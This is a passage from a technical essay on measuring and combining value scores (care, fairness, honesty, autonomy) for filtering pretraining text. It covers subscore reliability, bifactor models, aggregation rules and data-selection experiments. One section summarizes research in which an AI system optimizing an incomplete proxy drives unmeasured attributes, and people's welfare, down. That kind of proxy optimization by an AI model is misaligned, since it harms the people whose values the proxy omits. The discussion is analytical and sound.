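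With no ratings at all, the best guess for a document's honesty is the corpus average. A predictor improves on that guess by a proportion equal to its squared correlation with true honesty. For the honesty score itself, this proportion is just its reliability. The total's error is unrelated to true honesty, so its proportion is:

(correlation of true honesty with the true total)² × reliability of the total

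Suppose the honesty score has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has a reliability of 0.90. If true honesty correlates at 0.95 with the true total, the total explains 0.95² × 0.90 = 0.81 of the variance in true honesty. The honesty score explains 0.70, so the total is the better measure of honesty. If the correlation is 0.80, the total explains only 0.58 and the honesty score is better. The two are equally good at a correlation of 0.88.

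The test shows why a correlation matrix alone can't settle the matter. Take the first section's document, with its lone 1 for honesty and total score of 3, and the matrix with every correlation at 0.6. Suppose that every attribute has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of its true honesty depends on how reliable the ratings are:

| | Reliability 0.70 | Reliability 0.90 |
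|---|---|---|
| Value of the honesty score as a predictor | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Value of the total as a predictor | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Estimate from the honesty score alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Estimate from the total alone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Best estimate from both | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With the less reliable ratings, the lone 1 is mostly rating error. Only a quarter of the variance in the honesty score's departure from the document's average is real, compared with three quarters for the more reliable ratings. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that this proportion, the reliability of the departure, also limits the share of an outside outcome's variance that a separate score can explain beyond the total.

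The same calculation gives the reliability at which separate scores start to beat a total, if all attributes are equally reliable and equally correlated. Applied to ratings from earlier sections, it gives very different thresholds:

| Ratings | Attributes | Correlation | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations labels in *MoVa* | 5 | 0.18 (average) | 0.37 |
| Human experts on coherence and consistency | 2 | 0.315 | 0.51 |
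| The all-0.6 matrix | 4 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 on coherence and consistency | 2 | 0.979 | 0.99 |

Labels for moral foundations probably pass. GPT-4's two summary scores almost certainly don't, at least when it produces both in one answer.

### What the test found in exams

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, work through an exam for prospective elementary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Only mathematics passed:

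| Subject | Subscore | Total | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The last column shows a third option, a weighted average of the subscore and the total. Their imaginary candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. The candidate's estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from the weighted average. The weighted average predicts better than either score alone in all four subjects, so a developer need not discard a subscore that fails Haberman's test if it can be combined with the total. For documents, this would mean keeping the honesty score but moving it toward the value predicted from the other attributes.

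A moderate correlation between subscores can be misleading. In another of their examples, a fifth-grade test, scores for word meaning and comprehension correlate at 0.65. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.92, and neither subscore meets the criterion for adding information to the total.

Subscores often fail the test for added value. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, examined 25 exams and found that 16 had no subscore that passed and the other nine had only some. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest* reports that 16 of 94 subtests, possibly from the same exams, passed. Sinharay's simulations suggest that to pass, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85.

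To show what happens with fewer questions, Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions of the teachers' exam into three short forms, each with ten questions per subject. Of the 384 people who did well in mathematics and poorly in science on the first form, only 68% scored higher in mathematics than in science on the second. Of the 373 people with the opposite profile, 49% scored higher in science on the second form. The two percentages differ partly because the mathematics questions were easier, but neither profile was reliable enough to decide what someone should study.

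These failure rates probably overstate the problem for value rubrics. Exam subscores often come from tests built to measure one overall skill, whereas a value rubric defines its attributes separately. Personality questionnaires do the same, and in one that Sinharay and colleagues cite, 30 scales of only eight items each had an average reliability of 0.75. But scores must also be distinct to add information, and attributes with separate definitions can still receive nearly identical ratings.

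The closest case to scoring documents is a study of essays, *Automated Trait Scores for TOEFL® Writing Tasks* (Attali and Sinharay, 2015). The researchers used e-rater, a program that scores essays on an English exam, to score each essay on four traits: word choice, grammatical conventions, fluency and organization, and content. Each candidate had written two essays, so the researchers could check whether a trait score on one essay was easier to predict from the same trait on the other essay or from the other essay's total. The results supported separate trait scores. But e-rater computes traits from measured features of the text, so it is less prone to halo than a language model that judges the page as a whole.

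### Whether the bifactor model fits too easily

Critics of the bifactor model object that it fits better in nearly every comparison. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that the bifactor model fitted batteries of mental ability tests better than the higher-order model in 164 of 166 chi-square comparisons. In the higher-order model, the general factor affects items only through the attributes. For example, it influences a document's honesty, which then influences the honesty items. This structure forces the ratio of general to specific loadings to be the same for all items of an attribute. The bifactor model drops that restriction, so it can always fit at least as well, but the extra freedom also means it can fit accidental patterns in the data.

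*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* compared the two models on data in which the higher-order model was true. On one common fit index, the bifactor model still fit better in more than 99% of comparisons. The researchers found no bias in the indices themselves. They argue that fit indices show whether a model describes the data adequately, and that using them to choose between models is a mistake.

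This criticism weakens the claim that the bifactor structure is the true one more than it weakens the variance split. In the example with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio is the same for every item, so the higher-order model also fits perfectly and gives the same 34%. A model with four correlated factors and no general factor would fit perfectly too, with correlations of 0.59 between the factors. The team can tell that the attributes are distinct without choosing between these models.

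Supporters of the bifactor model have also moved away from relying on fit. *Evaluating bifactor models* criticizes researchers for usually stopping at the finding that the model fits best and neglecting indices such as omega and explained common variance. In *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology*, Waldman (2023) recommends looking at the size and precision of the loadings and how the factors relate to outside variables.

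Poor fit doesn't always matter in practice either. Reise and colleagues forced a one-factor model onto nine items in three groups, with the same loadings of 0.6 and 0.5. The model failed the conventional cutoffs on all three fit indices they used. Yet it estimated the general factor's link to an outside outcome at 0.46, when the true value was 0.50. With general loadings of 0.3 and specific loadings of 0.6, the estimate fell to 0.35. The first result favors a total score, but the outcome in these simulations depended only on the general factor, so a developer who cares about honesty in particular can't count on an error that small.

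Hardy and colleagues used two stricter checks on their benchmark data. They tested how well each model predicted answers it had not seen, and they refitted the models after assigning questions to benchmarks at random. Flexible models could still fit well with random assignments, as the critics would expect. A bifactor model with correlated specific factors fit best of the six structures but predicted unseen answers much worse than the standard bifactor model (0.77 against 0.95, where 0.5 is chance). Prediction alone isn't decisive, though, because a model with six unrelated factors and no general factor also scored 0.95 but couldn't reproduce the correlations between benchmarks.

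Grouped data can cause a different error. Strauss and Preacher warn that data with several levels can falsely appear to have a bifactor structure. Web pages are grouped because pages from one site share authors, topics and editorial rules. If sites differ in overall tone while pages within a site differ in particular values, an analysis that ignores the sites mixes the two patterns. Sampling one page per site would avoid this.

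### What a team would need to collect

Both methods need more than one rating per attribute. The bifactor model requires at least three differently worded items for each attribute, all answered for the same documents. Haberman's test requires the reliability of every attribute score and of the total, the standard deviations, and the correlations between attributes. A team should run both analyses with and without blank documents, because blank documents inflate the general factor.

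Reliability is hard to estimate for a language model. A model that runs without randomness gives the same score every time, so repeated runs would put its reliability at 1. Every attribute would then pass Haberman's test, because the total's figure can't exceed 1. The team needs to measure agreement between different raters, or at least between different prompt wordings in separate calls. It could follow Attali and Sinharay and predict one rater's honesty score separately from another rater's honesty score and from that other rater's total. In the previous section's example, where two raters have unrelated impressions and the total is the sum of care and honesty, those correlations are 0.50 and 0.40. Sunkavalli's essay scores would already allow this comparison for writing.

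If people rate a few hundred documents as a check, chance can also affect the result. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method uses estimates from a sample but ignores their uncertainty. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, provides significance tests to address this.

Even reliable specific variance may have nothing to do with values. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* describes bifactor models of a distress questionnaire with one specific factor for the positively phrased items and another for the negatively phrased ones. Those factors reflect phrasing at least as much as kinds of distress, and the same could happen in a value rubric that mixes the two phrasings. Wording can also inflate the general factor. *Belief in a Just What?* notes that subscales with nearly identical item stems may correlate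 highly for that reason alone. Any rubric that reuses one sentence and changes only the name of the value runs this risk.

Halo can also operate within one attribute. If a model answers three honesty questions in a row, its first answer may influence the next two, and the honesty items will then share variance that care items lack. Honesty would look like a separate dimension in the scores only because the first answer influenced the others.

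A second rater with its own wording of the items would show whether the specific factor is real. In the example with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5, one rater's honesty items correlate at 0.61 with each other and at 0.36 with care items. Suppose the general factor is real and both raters detect it equally well. If the specific factor is real too, the two raters' honesty items will also correlate at 0.61. If it comes only from wording or from answering in sequence, they will correlate at 0.36, the same as one rater's honesty items with the other's care items.

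## What averaging a value profile hides

Even after a second rater has confirmed that honesty varies independently, a developer still has to decide how much a high care score should make up for a low honesty score. Taking a plain average settles this without discussion, because it lets one point of care replace one point of honesty everywhere on the scale.

### Three documents with the same average

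Here are three invented documents, scored from 0 to 5:

| Document | Care | Fairness | Honesty | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an essay urging families to hide a diagnosis from a sick relative | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| B, a blunt guide to consent | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| C, a text that is middling on everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The essay's warmth cancels out its advice to deceive. Other rules for combining the same scores give other orders:

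| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with honesty counted twice | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | B, C, A |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 3 | C first, A and B tied |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | C first, A and B tied |
| At least 3 on every attribute | drop | drop | keep | only C survives |

Counting care twice instead of honesty would put A first, with 3.4. A high score can't make up for a low one under the minimum, but it partly can under the geometric mean. If A's honesty rose from 1 to 2, its care could fall from 5 to 2.5 without changing the geometric mean, so adding a point to a document's lowest score raises that mean the most.

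A and B have the same four numbers in a different order, so any rule that treats the attributes alike gives A and B the same score. A developer who wants to keep the guide and drop the essay has to decide that honesty or autonomy matters more than care or fairness. One way to do this is to require at least 3 for honesty and average the other attributes, which keeps B and C.

Stricter rules, such as the minimum and the geometric mean, have problems too. If 0 means that a text never touches on a value, both give a physics textbook a score of 0 because it never mentions care. The geometric mean also doesn't make sense on a signed scale, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

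Strict rules that require a minimum score on every attribute are also more vulnerable to rating errors. Suppose a document's four true scores are each one standard deviation of rating error above the required 3, and the errors are normal and independent. The document has an 84% chance of passing each requirement but only a 50% chance of passing all four. The average of its four scores would clear 3 about 98% of the time, because averaging halves the standard deviation of the error. A team that uses strict rules therefore needs more reliable ratings than a team that averages, or else lower minimums.

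An easy precaution is to try several rules and see whether the result changes. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) compares four ways of combining three ratings of chatbots' behavior. It finds the same broad pattern under each, and uses multiplication for its headline figure as the most conservative choice. For documents like A, B and C, the result would change, and the developer would know that it depended on the choice of rule.

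### How closely an average follows one attribute

These three profiles are unusual by design. In a whole corpus, the cost of averaging depends on how strongly the average correlates with each attribute. Suppose there are m attributes, each with a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at r. The sum of the attributes has a variance of m + m(m − 1)r, and its covariance with honesty is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the covariance by the sum's standard deviation gives:

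correlation with honesty = √((1 + (m − 1)r) / m)

The average has the same correlation as the sum, since dividing by m changes only the units. With four attributes, this correlation is the 0.84 mentioned earlier for r = 0.6, and 0.63 for r = 0.2. Adding attributes lowers the correlation. With twelve attributes at r = 0.2, it is only 0.52, although Cronbach's alpha rises from 0.50 to 0.75, so the longer rubric's total is more reliable but a worse guide to honesty.

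For a filter, the practical worry is that documents with a high average may be poor on one attribute. If scores are normally distributed, the share of kept documents that fall below the corpus median for honesty is:

| Documents kept | r = 0.6 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 18% | 28% |
| Top tenth | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Top hundredth | under 0.01% | 1.7% |

A strict cutoff is therefore safer on this measure than a loose one. But honesty is only one of four attributes, and at r = 0.2, about a third of the documents in the top tenth fall below the median on at least one of the four.

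These figures are easy to check by simulating random profiles, which also works for scores that aren't normal. That matters for the web, where many documents may be blank. In the first section's corpus, 80% of documents were blank and the attributes were unrelated in the rest. The formula gives a correlation of 0.95 between the average and honesty for this corpus, but the top tenth by average is just the higher-scoring half of the documents with moral content. If the scores of documents with moral content are normal, a third of the documents kept are less honest than the typical document with moral content.

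### Spread as a hidden weight

Averaging gives each attribute the same weight, but attributes whose scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. If care has a standard deviation of 1.5, honesty has one of 0.5 and the two are uncorrelated, care accounts for 90% of the variance of their sum, so a developer who averages them unintentionally leaves honesty with little effect on the ranking.

Survey ratings can show the same effect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated how important seven attributes of chatbot replies were to them, from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, with a standard deviation of 14.3. The attribute labeled "values" had the lowest average, 54.2, with a standard deviation of 26.3. If each person's ratings were added up and the attributes were uncorrelated, "values" would have the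 most influence on the total, contributing 3.4 times as much variance as helpfulness.

The usual remedy is to standardize each attribute by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This can separate documents that had tied. Suppose all four attributes have a mean of 3, with a standard deviation of 2 for care and fairness and 1 for honesty and autonomy. The standardized averages are then −0.375 for A, 0.375 for B and 0 for C. Standardizing isn't neutral either, because it makes a document's score depend on which other documents are in the corpus. It can also magnify rating errors in an attribute that hardly varies.

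### Profiles that no weighted sum puts first

Some balanced documents can't rank first under any choice of weights, even though no other document beats them on every attribute. Suppose three documents have profiles of (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2.8, 2.8), and the two attributes have weights w and 1 − w. The first two documents score 1 + 4w and 5 − 4w, which add up to 6, so at least one of them scores 3 or more. The balanced document always scores 2.8, so it never ranks first. The minimum and the geometric mean both rank it first.

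This limit applies to choosing the single best option, but a corpus filter keeps millions of documents. With w = 0.7, the scores are 3.8, 2.2 and 2.8, so a filter that keeps the top two includes the balanced document. With equal weights and a cutoff of 2.5, all three pass. A weighted sum puts balanced documents at a disadvantage but doesn't necessarily exclude them.

It is also unclear whether each document has to be balanced. A corpus with equal numbers of (5, 1) and (1, 5) documents averages 3 on both attributes, slightly more than a corpus of (2.8, 2.8) documents. Likewise, a corpus that is half A and half B has the same averages as one that is all C. Imbalance within a document wouldn't matter if a model learned only from the corpus's averages, but it would if the model can learn from the essay that kindness excuses deception. Only training experiments can show which is closer to the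 truth.

If its weights are unequal enough, a single number can limit how much a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on a reward that adds a bonus for finding useful material to a score for the final answer. Both are measured from 0 to 1, but the bonus is then multiplied by 0.25. A perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one, although an answer scoring 0.5 with a full bonus still beats one scoring 0.7 with none. Before choosing 0.25, the researchers checked how often different coefficients reversed the order of saved examples, and a developer could do the same with a sample of documents.

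With whole-number scores from 0 to 5, the same method can give honesty strict priority by adding 0.05 times the sum of the other three scores to the honesty score. This bonus can't exceed 0.75, so it only breaks ties between documents with the same honesty score. A gets 1.55, B gets 5.35 and C gets 3.45.

### Attributes that the rubric leaves out

All the rules so far use all four scores. A total can also go wrong because of something it never measured. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective, the proxy, mentions only some of them. They assume the following:

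- The person always prefers more of any attribute, other things being equal.
- Every attribute uses up a limited resource, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- The robot improves the proxy as far as it can go, and the proxy always rises with each attribute it mentions.

If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase one the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

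Reaching the minimum needn't be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives a condition that holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can push welfare below any chosen level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for any level of welfare, however low, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.

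One example is a recommender system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, so welfare is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose none can fall below 0 and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where welfare is 16. The system maximizes a proxy, revenue plus engagement. As the proxy rises, the system might pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where welfare peaks at 20. It ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where welfare is 14.1. A designer who watched only the early stages would have seen the proxy and welfare rise together.

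The theorem concerns attributes the rubric leaves out, such as courage or accuracy about science. Averaging care, fairness, honesty and autonomy isn't this kind of mistake, because all four are in the total. The theorem's assumptions also fit filtering poorly, because a filter picks from pages that already exist and can't keep lowering one attribute to raise another. Under normality, keeping the top tenth by total score shifts the average of an unscored attribute by 1.75 standard deviations times that attribute's correlation with the total. The average rises by 0.35 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.2 and falls by 0.53 at −0.3. The theorem becomes more relevant if a developer has a model write or rewrite text to score well, because the text can then change for as long as the score keeps improving.

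Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the robot can hold constant the attributes that the proxy omits, optimizing a suitable proxy won't reduce welfare. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Each round of revision then improves welfare under further assumptions, including that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with others that propose limiting how hard a system optimizes. For a corpus, the equivalent would be to measure some unscored attributes before and after filtering, and to loosen the cutoff or revise the rubric if they drop.

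### The dispute over scalar reward

A similar argument exists in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximizing one numerical reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger still needs perception, memory and planning. The paper notes that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and it treats learning with several objectives as a special case that a general solution would cover.

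Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They point out that some balanced options do not score highest under any linear weighting, and that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as strict priority for one objective.

Both technical objections are weaker for documents than for agents. An agent's objective adds up the rewards from each step. If one step yields (4, 0) and the next (0, 4), the minimum is 0 each time, but the minimum of the two totals is 4, so scoring each step by its minimum would misjudge the whole. A filter receives a document's complete profile at once and can apply any formula to it. A single number fails to capture strict priority among attributes only when the scales are continuous. Four attributes scored in whole numbers from 0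 to 5 allow 1,296 profiles, which a developer could number in any order.

Their practical arguments apply better to document scores. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again. The first agent can also explain a bad decision by showing which trade-off it made. Similarly, a developer with stored profiles can change the weight on honesty without rating the corpus again, and can tell a critic why the filter dropped a page.

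The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues try to explain where abilities come from, and they explicitly separate their hypothesis from the claim that rewards can express every goal. In their example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to build tools and found a corporation. The number of pebbles collected would still be a poor summary of human values. Vamplew and colleagues find the example alarming and object that Silver and colleagues give no guidance on which reward would be safe. An agent can become capable by maximizing a poorly chosen total, so the hypothesis does not support averaging values.

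### Values that may not be rankable

Vamplew and colleagues go further and call people's moral values incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. As evidence they cite psychological research on moral foundations and basic values, which can show that values are distinct but not that people are unable to weigh them against each other. For example, price and comfort are distinct, but people trade one for the other when they choose a train ticket.

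The philosophical case against a total score is that two documents can be unequal in value without either being better. Suppose a careful reader thinks that neither the essay on hiding a diagnosis nor the guide to consent is better than the other. If they were exactly equal, correcting a minor factual error in the essay would make it better than the guide. But the reader may think the corrected essay is better than the original and still not better than the guide. In that case, the original essay and the guide were not equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this pattern the mark of incommensurability. A total score can't represent it, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

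A skeptic can reply that one document is better and the reader just doesn't know which, in the same way that a rough set of scales can fail to register a small weight even though the objects on it have definite weights. The example can't rule this out. In practice, both explanations call for the same caution, because a difference of 0.1 between the documents' totals would be spurious precision either way.

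One response is to rank two documents only when one scores higher on every attribute, and to leave the other pairs unranked. With four independent attributes, this rule ranks 12.5% of pairs. If the attributes are normally distributed and each pair of them has a correlation of 0.5, it ranks 40%. How often documents are incomparable therefore depends partly on how strongly their scores correlate. Whatever the right philosophical view of incomparability is, a developer has to choose between values less often when the corpus has a stronger general factor.

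### Whether people would choose the same weights

If people broadly agreed on the weights, a developer could adopt them. OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings that bear on this from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants saw contentious requests to a chatbot and, for each one, rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

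Many of the criteria conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion with a positive average rating is that the response should avoid moral commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should assess the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues call some of the differences between participants irreconcilable, and say that a single score for a disputed request always reflects a particular compromise.

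Their own formula illustrates this. For each criterion that a reply meets, it adds the average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If half the participants rate a criterion +8 and the other half −8, its average is 0, the same as if everyone had rated it 0. Here one person's rating offsets another's, rather than one attribute offsetting another. The fourth root also creates a hidden weight. A new criterion has been rated only by its author, so a rating of +10 adds 10 points, while a criterion that 16 people rate +4 on average adds 8.

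The scores still predict preferences to some extent. In a follow-up with 982 participants and 140 requests, the reply with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A shorter version, with at most four compatible criteria per request and equal weights, did about as well, at 76%. Dawes found that equal weights can work when the indicators point the same way, and the researchers had removed conflicting criteria from this version. Neither version could do better than a compromise on requests where people wanted opposite things.

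Hitzig and colleagues don't report how much of the variation in ratings reflects lasting differences between people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found some evidence of such differences in PRISM, where participants differed consistently in how much weight they gave to several concrete features of replies, especially length. But with a median of six conversations per person, individual weights were hard to estimate. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while improving the model shared by everyone added 1.11 points. A developer with little data on each person therefore gains almost nothing by trying to model these individual differences.

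People can also agree on a word but disagree about what it means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied 1,500 PRISM participants' own descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Some of those who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. A single honesty score may therefore average several attributes. The low figures for other values may understate their importance, because participants wrote only a few sentences. When the same survey asked about seven attributes directly, participants rated the importance of each above 50 out of 100 on average.

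All of these ratings concern chatbot replies. Nobody appears to have asked a comparable group how to weight values in web documents, where the writer isn't answering anyone's request and readers may be more tolerant of harsh or one-sided text.

### When to combine the scores

Every document ends up either in the corpus or out of it, so any filter must turn the whole profile into a yes or a no, which is even less informative than an average. No filter avoids scalarization, but that doesn't mean documents have a true ranking. A developer can keep both the essay and the guide, or drop both, without claiming to know which is better.

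The developer has to choose when to combine the scores and by what rule. Maini and colleagues' safety rubric combines the harms at the start, so if they later decided that insults matter more than brief mentions of weapons, they would have to rate the corpus again. With separate scores, they would only have to change a formula. Profiles also let the developer do something other than drop a page. The developer could add a comment to the essay on hiding a diagnosis, as Minder and colleagues did with harmful text, and leave the guide as it is.

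Scores kept separate until the end can still be combined with a plain average. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open language model, used another model to rate 6.2 million chatbot replies on four aspects, with a separate request for each, and then averaged the four scores. Correlations between the aspects ranged from 0.838 to 0.916. By the formula above, the average correlates at about 0.95 with each aspect, so it hides very little of the recorded scores. This check was possible only because the aspects were not combined earlier.

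However, one model gave all four ratings, so a halo effect may account for part of those correlations. An average can preserve nearly all the variation in a rater's scores and still miss differences between texts that the rater didn't detect.

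## Pretraining experiments that select text by one score or several

Several teams have rated web text on more than one attribute, selected documents by different rules and trained a new model on each selection. These experiments come closest to directly testing what is lost when scores are averaged. But the teams rated attributes such as educational value and writing style, and tested the models on science questions, reading comprehension and common sense. The results therefore show how collapsing scores changes which documents a filter keeps and how capable the trained model is, but not how it affects the model's values.

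### Four qualities in QuRating

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first such experiments and is now mainly of historical interest. The team had GPT-3.5-turbo compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four attributes: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and required expertise. They used a separate prompt for each attribute because the model's judgments got worse when one prompt covered all four. They then trained a smaller model on these judgments to score texts, and used it to rate a corpus of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Finally, they selected 30 billion tokens in several ways and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection.

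Wettig and colleagues describe the judgments as not strongly correlated across the four attributes. Most of the correlations were between 0.45 and 0.55, and the lowest, between required expertise and writing style, was 0.29. Judgments with correlations of this size can still appear to have a single dimension. If the other five correlations were all 0.5, the correlation matrix would have eigenvalues of 2.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, so the rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 would keep only one.

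The table shows average accuracy on ten tests. The first column is for models trained only on the highest-rated text, and the second is for models trained on random samples that favored higher-rated text but didn't exclude the rest. A model trained on text chosen at random, without regard to rating, scored 44.9%.

| Attribute | Highest-rated text only | Sample favoring high ratings |
|---|---|---|
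| Writing style | 43.4% | 45.0% |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| Educational value | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Required expertise | 43.9% | 46.0% |

Training on the highest-rated text helped on some tests and hurt on others. Selecting for required expertise raised reading comprehension by 1.9 points but lowered common sense by 6.3 points. Training on text that scored low on required expertise, or on facts and trivia, improved scores on all three common-sense tests. Dawes's equal weights work only if the developer knows whether more of each attribute is better, and here that depends on the test.

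Wettig and colleagues also merged the four samples, removed duplicates and randomly cut the result to 30 billion tokens. The model trained on this mix scored 45.7%, slightly below the 46.0% average of the four models trained on the separate samples. They suggest that including text selected for writing style, the weakest attribute, lowered the mix's score. The mix combined documents selected separately by each score, so it didn't test selecting documents by an average of the four scores.

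### Eleven scores and their principal components

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, propose a method that selects documents separately for each dimension. They call it ODiS, for Orthogonal Diversity-Aware Selection, and it has four steps:

1. A GPT model scores a sample of documents on 11 attributes, with a separate prompt for each. The attributes are coherence, conciseness, spelling, depth of knowledge, richness of knowledge, reasoning, educational value, practical helpfulness, difficulty, factual accuracy and completeness.
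2. Principal component analysis turns the 11 scores into uncorrelated components, and the method normally keeps the first four.
3. For each component, a small language model learns to predict the component score from the text and then rates the whole corpus.
4. The method takes the highest-scoring documents on each component, gives each component a quarter of the token budget and merges the four sets.

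Most correlations between the 11 scores were below 0.5 across 460,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu. Richness of knowledge correlated moderately with depth and completeness, and nearly all the attributes correlated somewhat with each other. He et al. call this "strong entanglement" in their introduction, which seems too strong for correlations of this size. FineWeb-Edu is already filtered, so range restriction may have changed the correlations.

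He and colleagues didn't standardize the scores, so the components depend partly on the length of the rating scales. Depth, reasoning and difficulty had scales up to 5, while educational value and factual accuracy had scales up to 3. The longer scales may partly explain why the first component mostly reflected knowledge quality and difficulty.

A high score on a later component isn't necessarily good either. If all the attributes correlate positively, the first component gives them all positive weights, and every later component must give some of them negative weights. For example, the documents scoring highest on the second component of the first section's two-pair matrix would be caring and fair but dishonest and disrespectful of autonomy, or the reverse, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. This may not matter much when selecting for quality, since a model can learn from a vivid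 story with few facts, but it makes ODiS a poor way to select text for its values.

For the main experiment, He and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the table, "top" means the 100 billion highest-scoring tokens, and "wide" means a random 100 billion from the highest-scoring 700 billion. The last column gives each row's average, recalculated from the five test scores in their tables.

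| Selection | Printed average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| First component, top | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| First component, wide | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Average of four components, top | 58.6% | 60.0% |
| Average of four components, wide | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Four components separately (ODiS) | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| The same four, in a second table | 65.6% | 65.6% |

Three of the printed averages don't match the scores in their rows. Two of them are in the rows that average the components, and swapping those rows' scores on the ARC-Easy test reproduces both averages exactly. The averages are therefore probably right, and the two ARC-Easy scores were probably swapped. No similar swap explains the mismatch for ODiS. The last two rows appear to describe the same setup, so differences of less than a point between selections probably mean little.

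In both sets of figures, selecting separately from four components beat averaging them. But averaging components differs from averaging the original scores. For example, in the two-pair matrix, the average of the first two components depends only on care and fairness, because the weights on honesty and autonomy cancel out. None of the results tables includes an average of the 11 original scores, so this experiment gives no direct evidence about how well that average would work.

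### Diversity as a rival explanation

ODiS may have done well because its text was more varied, whether or not the scores needed several dimensions. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) distinguishes quality methods, which score each document separately, from diversity measures, which describe a whole set. A developer can get varied text with a single score by taking high-scoring documents from many topics.

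He and colleagues agree that diversity matters and argue that separating the dimensions is the way to get it, but their results suggest that much of the improvement doesn't need separate dimensions. Selecting only the text that scored highest on the first component gave 57.1% accuracy. Drawing from a wider range of that component's scores raised accuracy to 63.4%, about 70% of the way to ODiS. Random selection reached 63.2%, so the wider range mostly undid the harm from choosing only top-scoring text. ODiS's lead of 2.4 to 3.1 points over random selection is therefore the more interesting gain. Drawing from a wide range of the third component reached 64.8%, the best result for a single score and only 0.8 to 1.5 points behind ODiS.

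By the printed averages, models trained on the top documents for a single ODiS component scored 57.1%, 57.1%, 60.6% and 62.5%, while merging the four sets gave at least 65.6%. Merging QuRating's four samples brought no such gain. Both mixes combined dimensions, so diversity explains the difference better, as each QuRating sample already covered a wide range of text while each ODiS set was narrow. The comparison isn't conclusive, because QuRating's attributes were correlated and one of them was weak.

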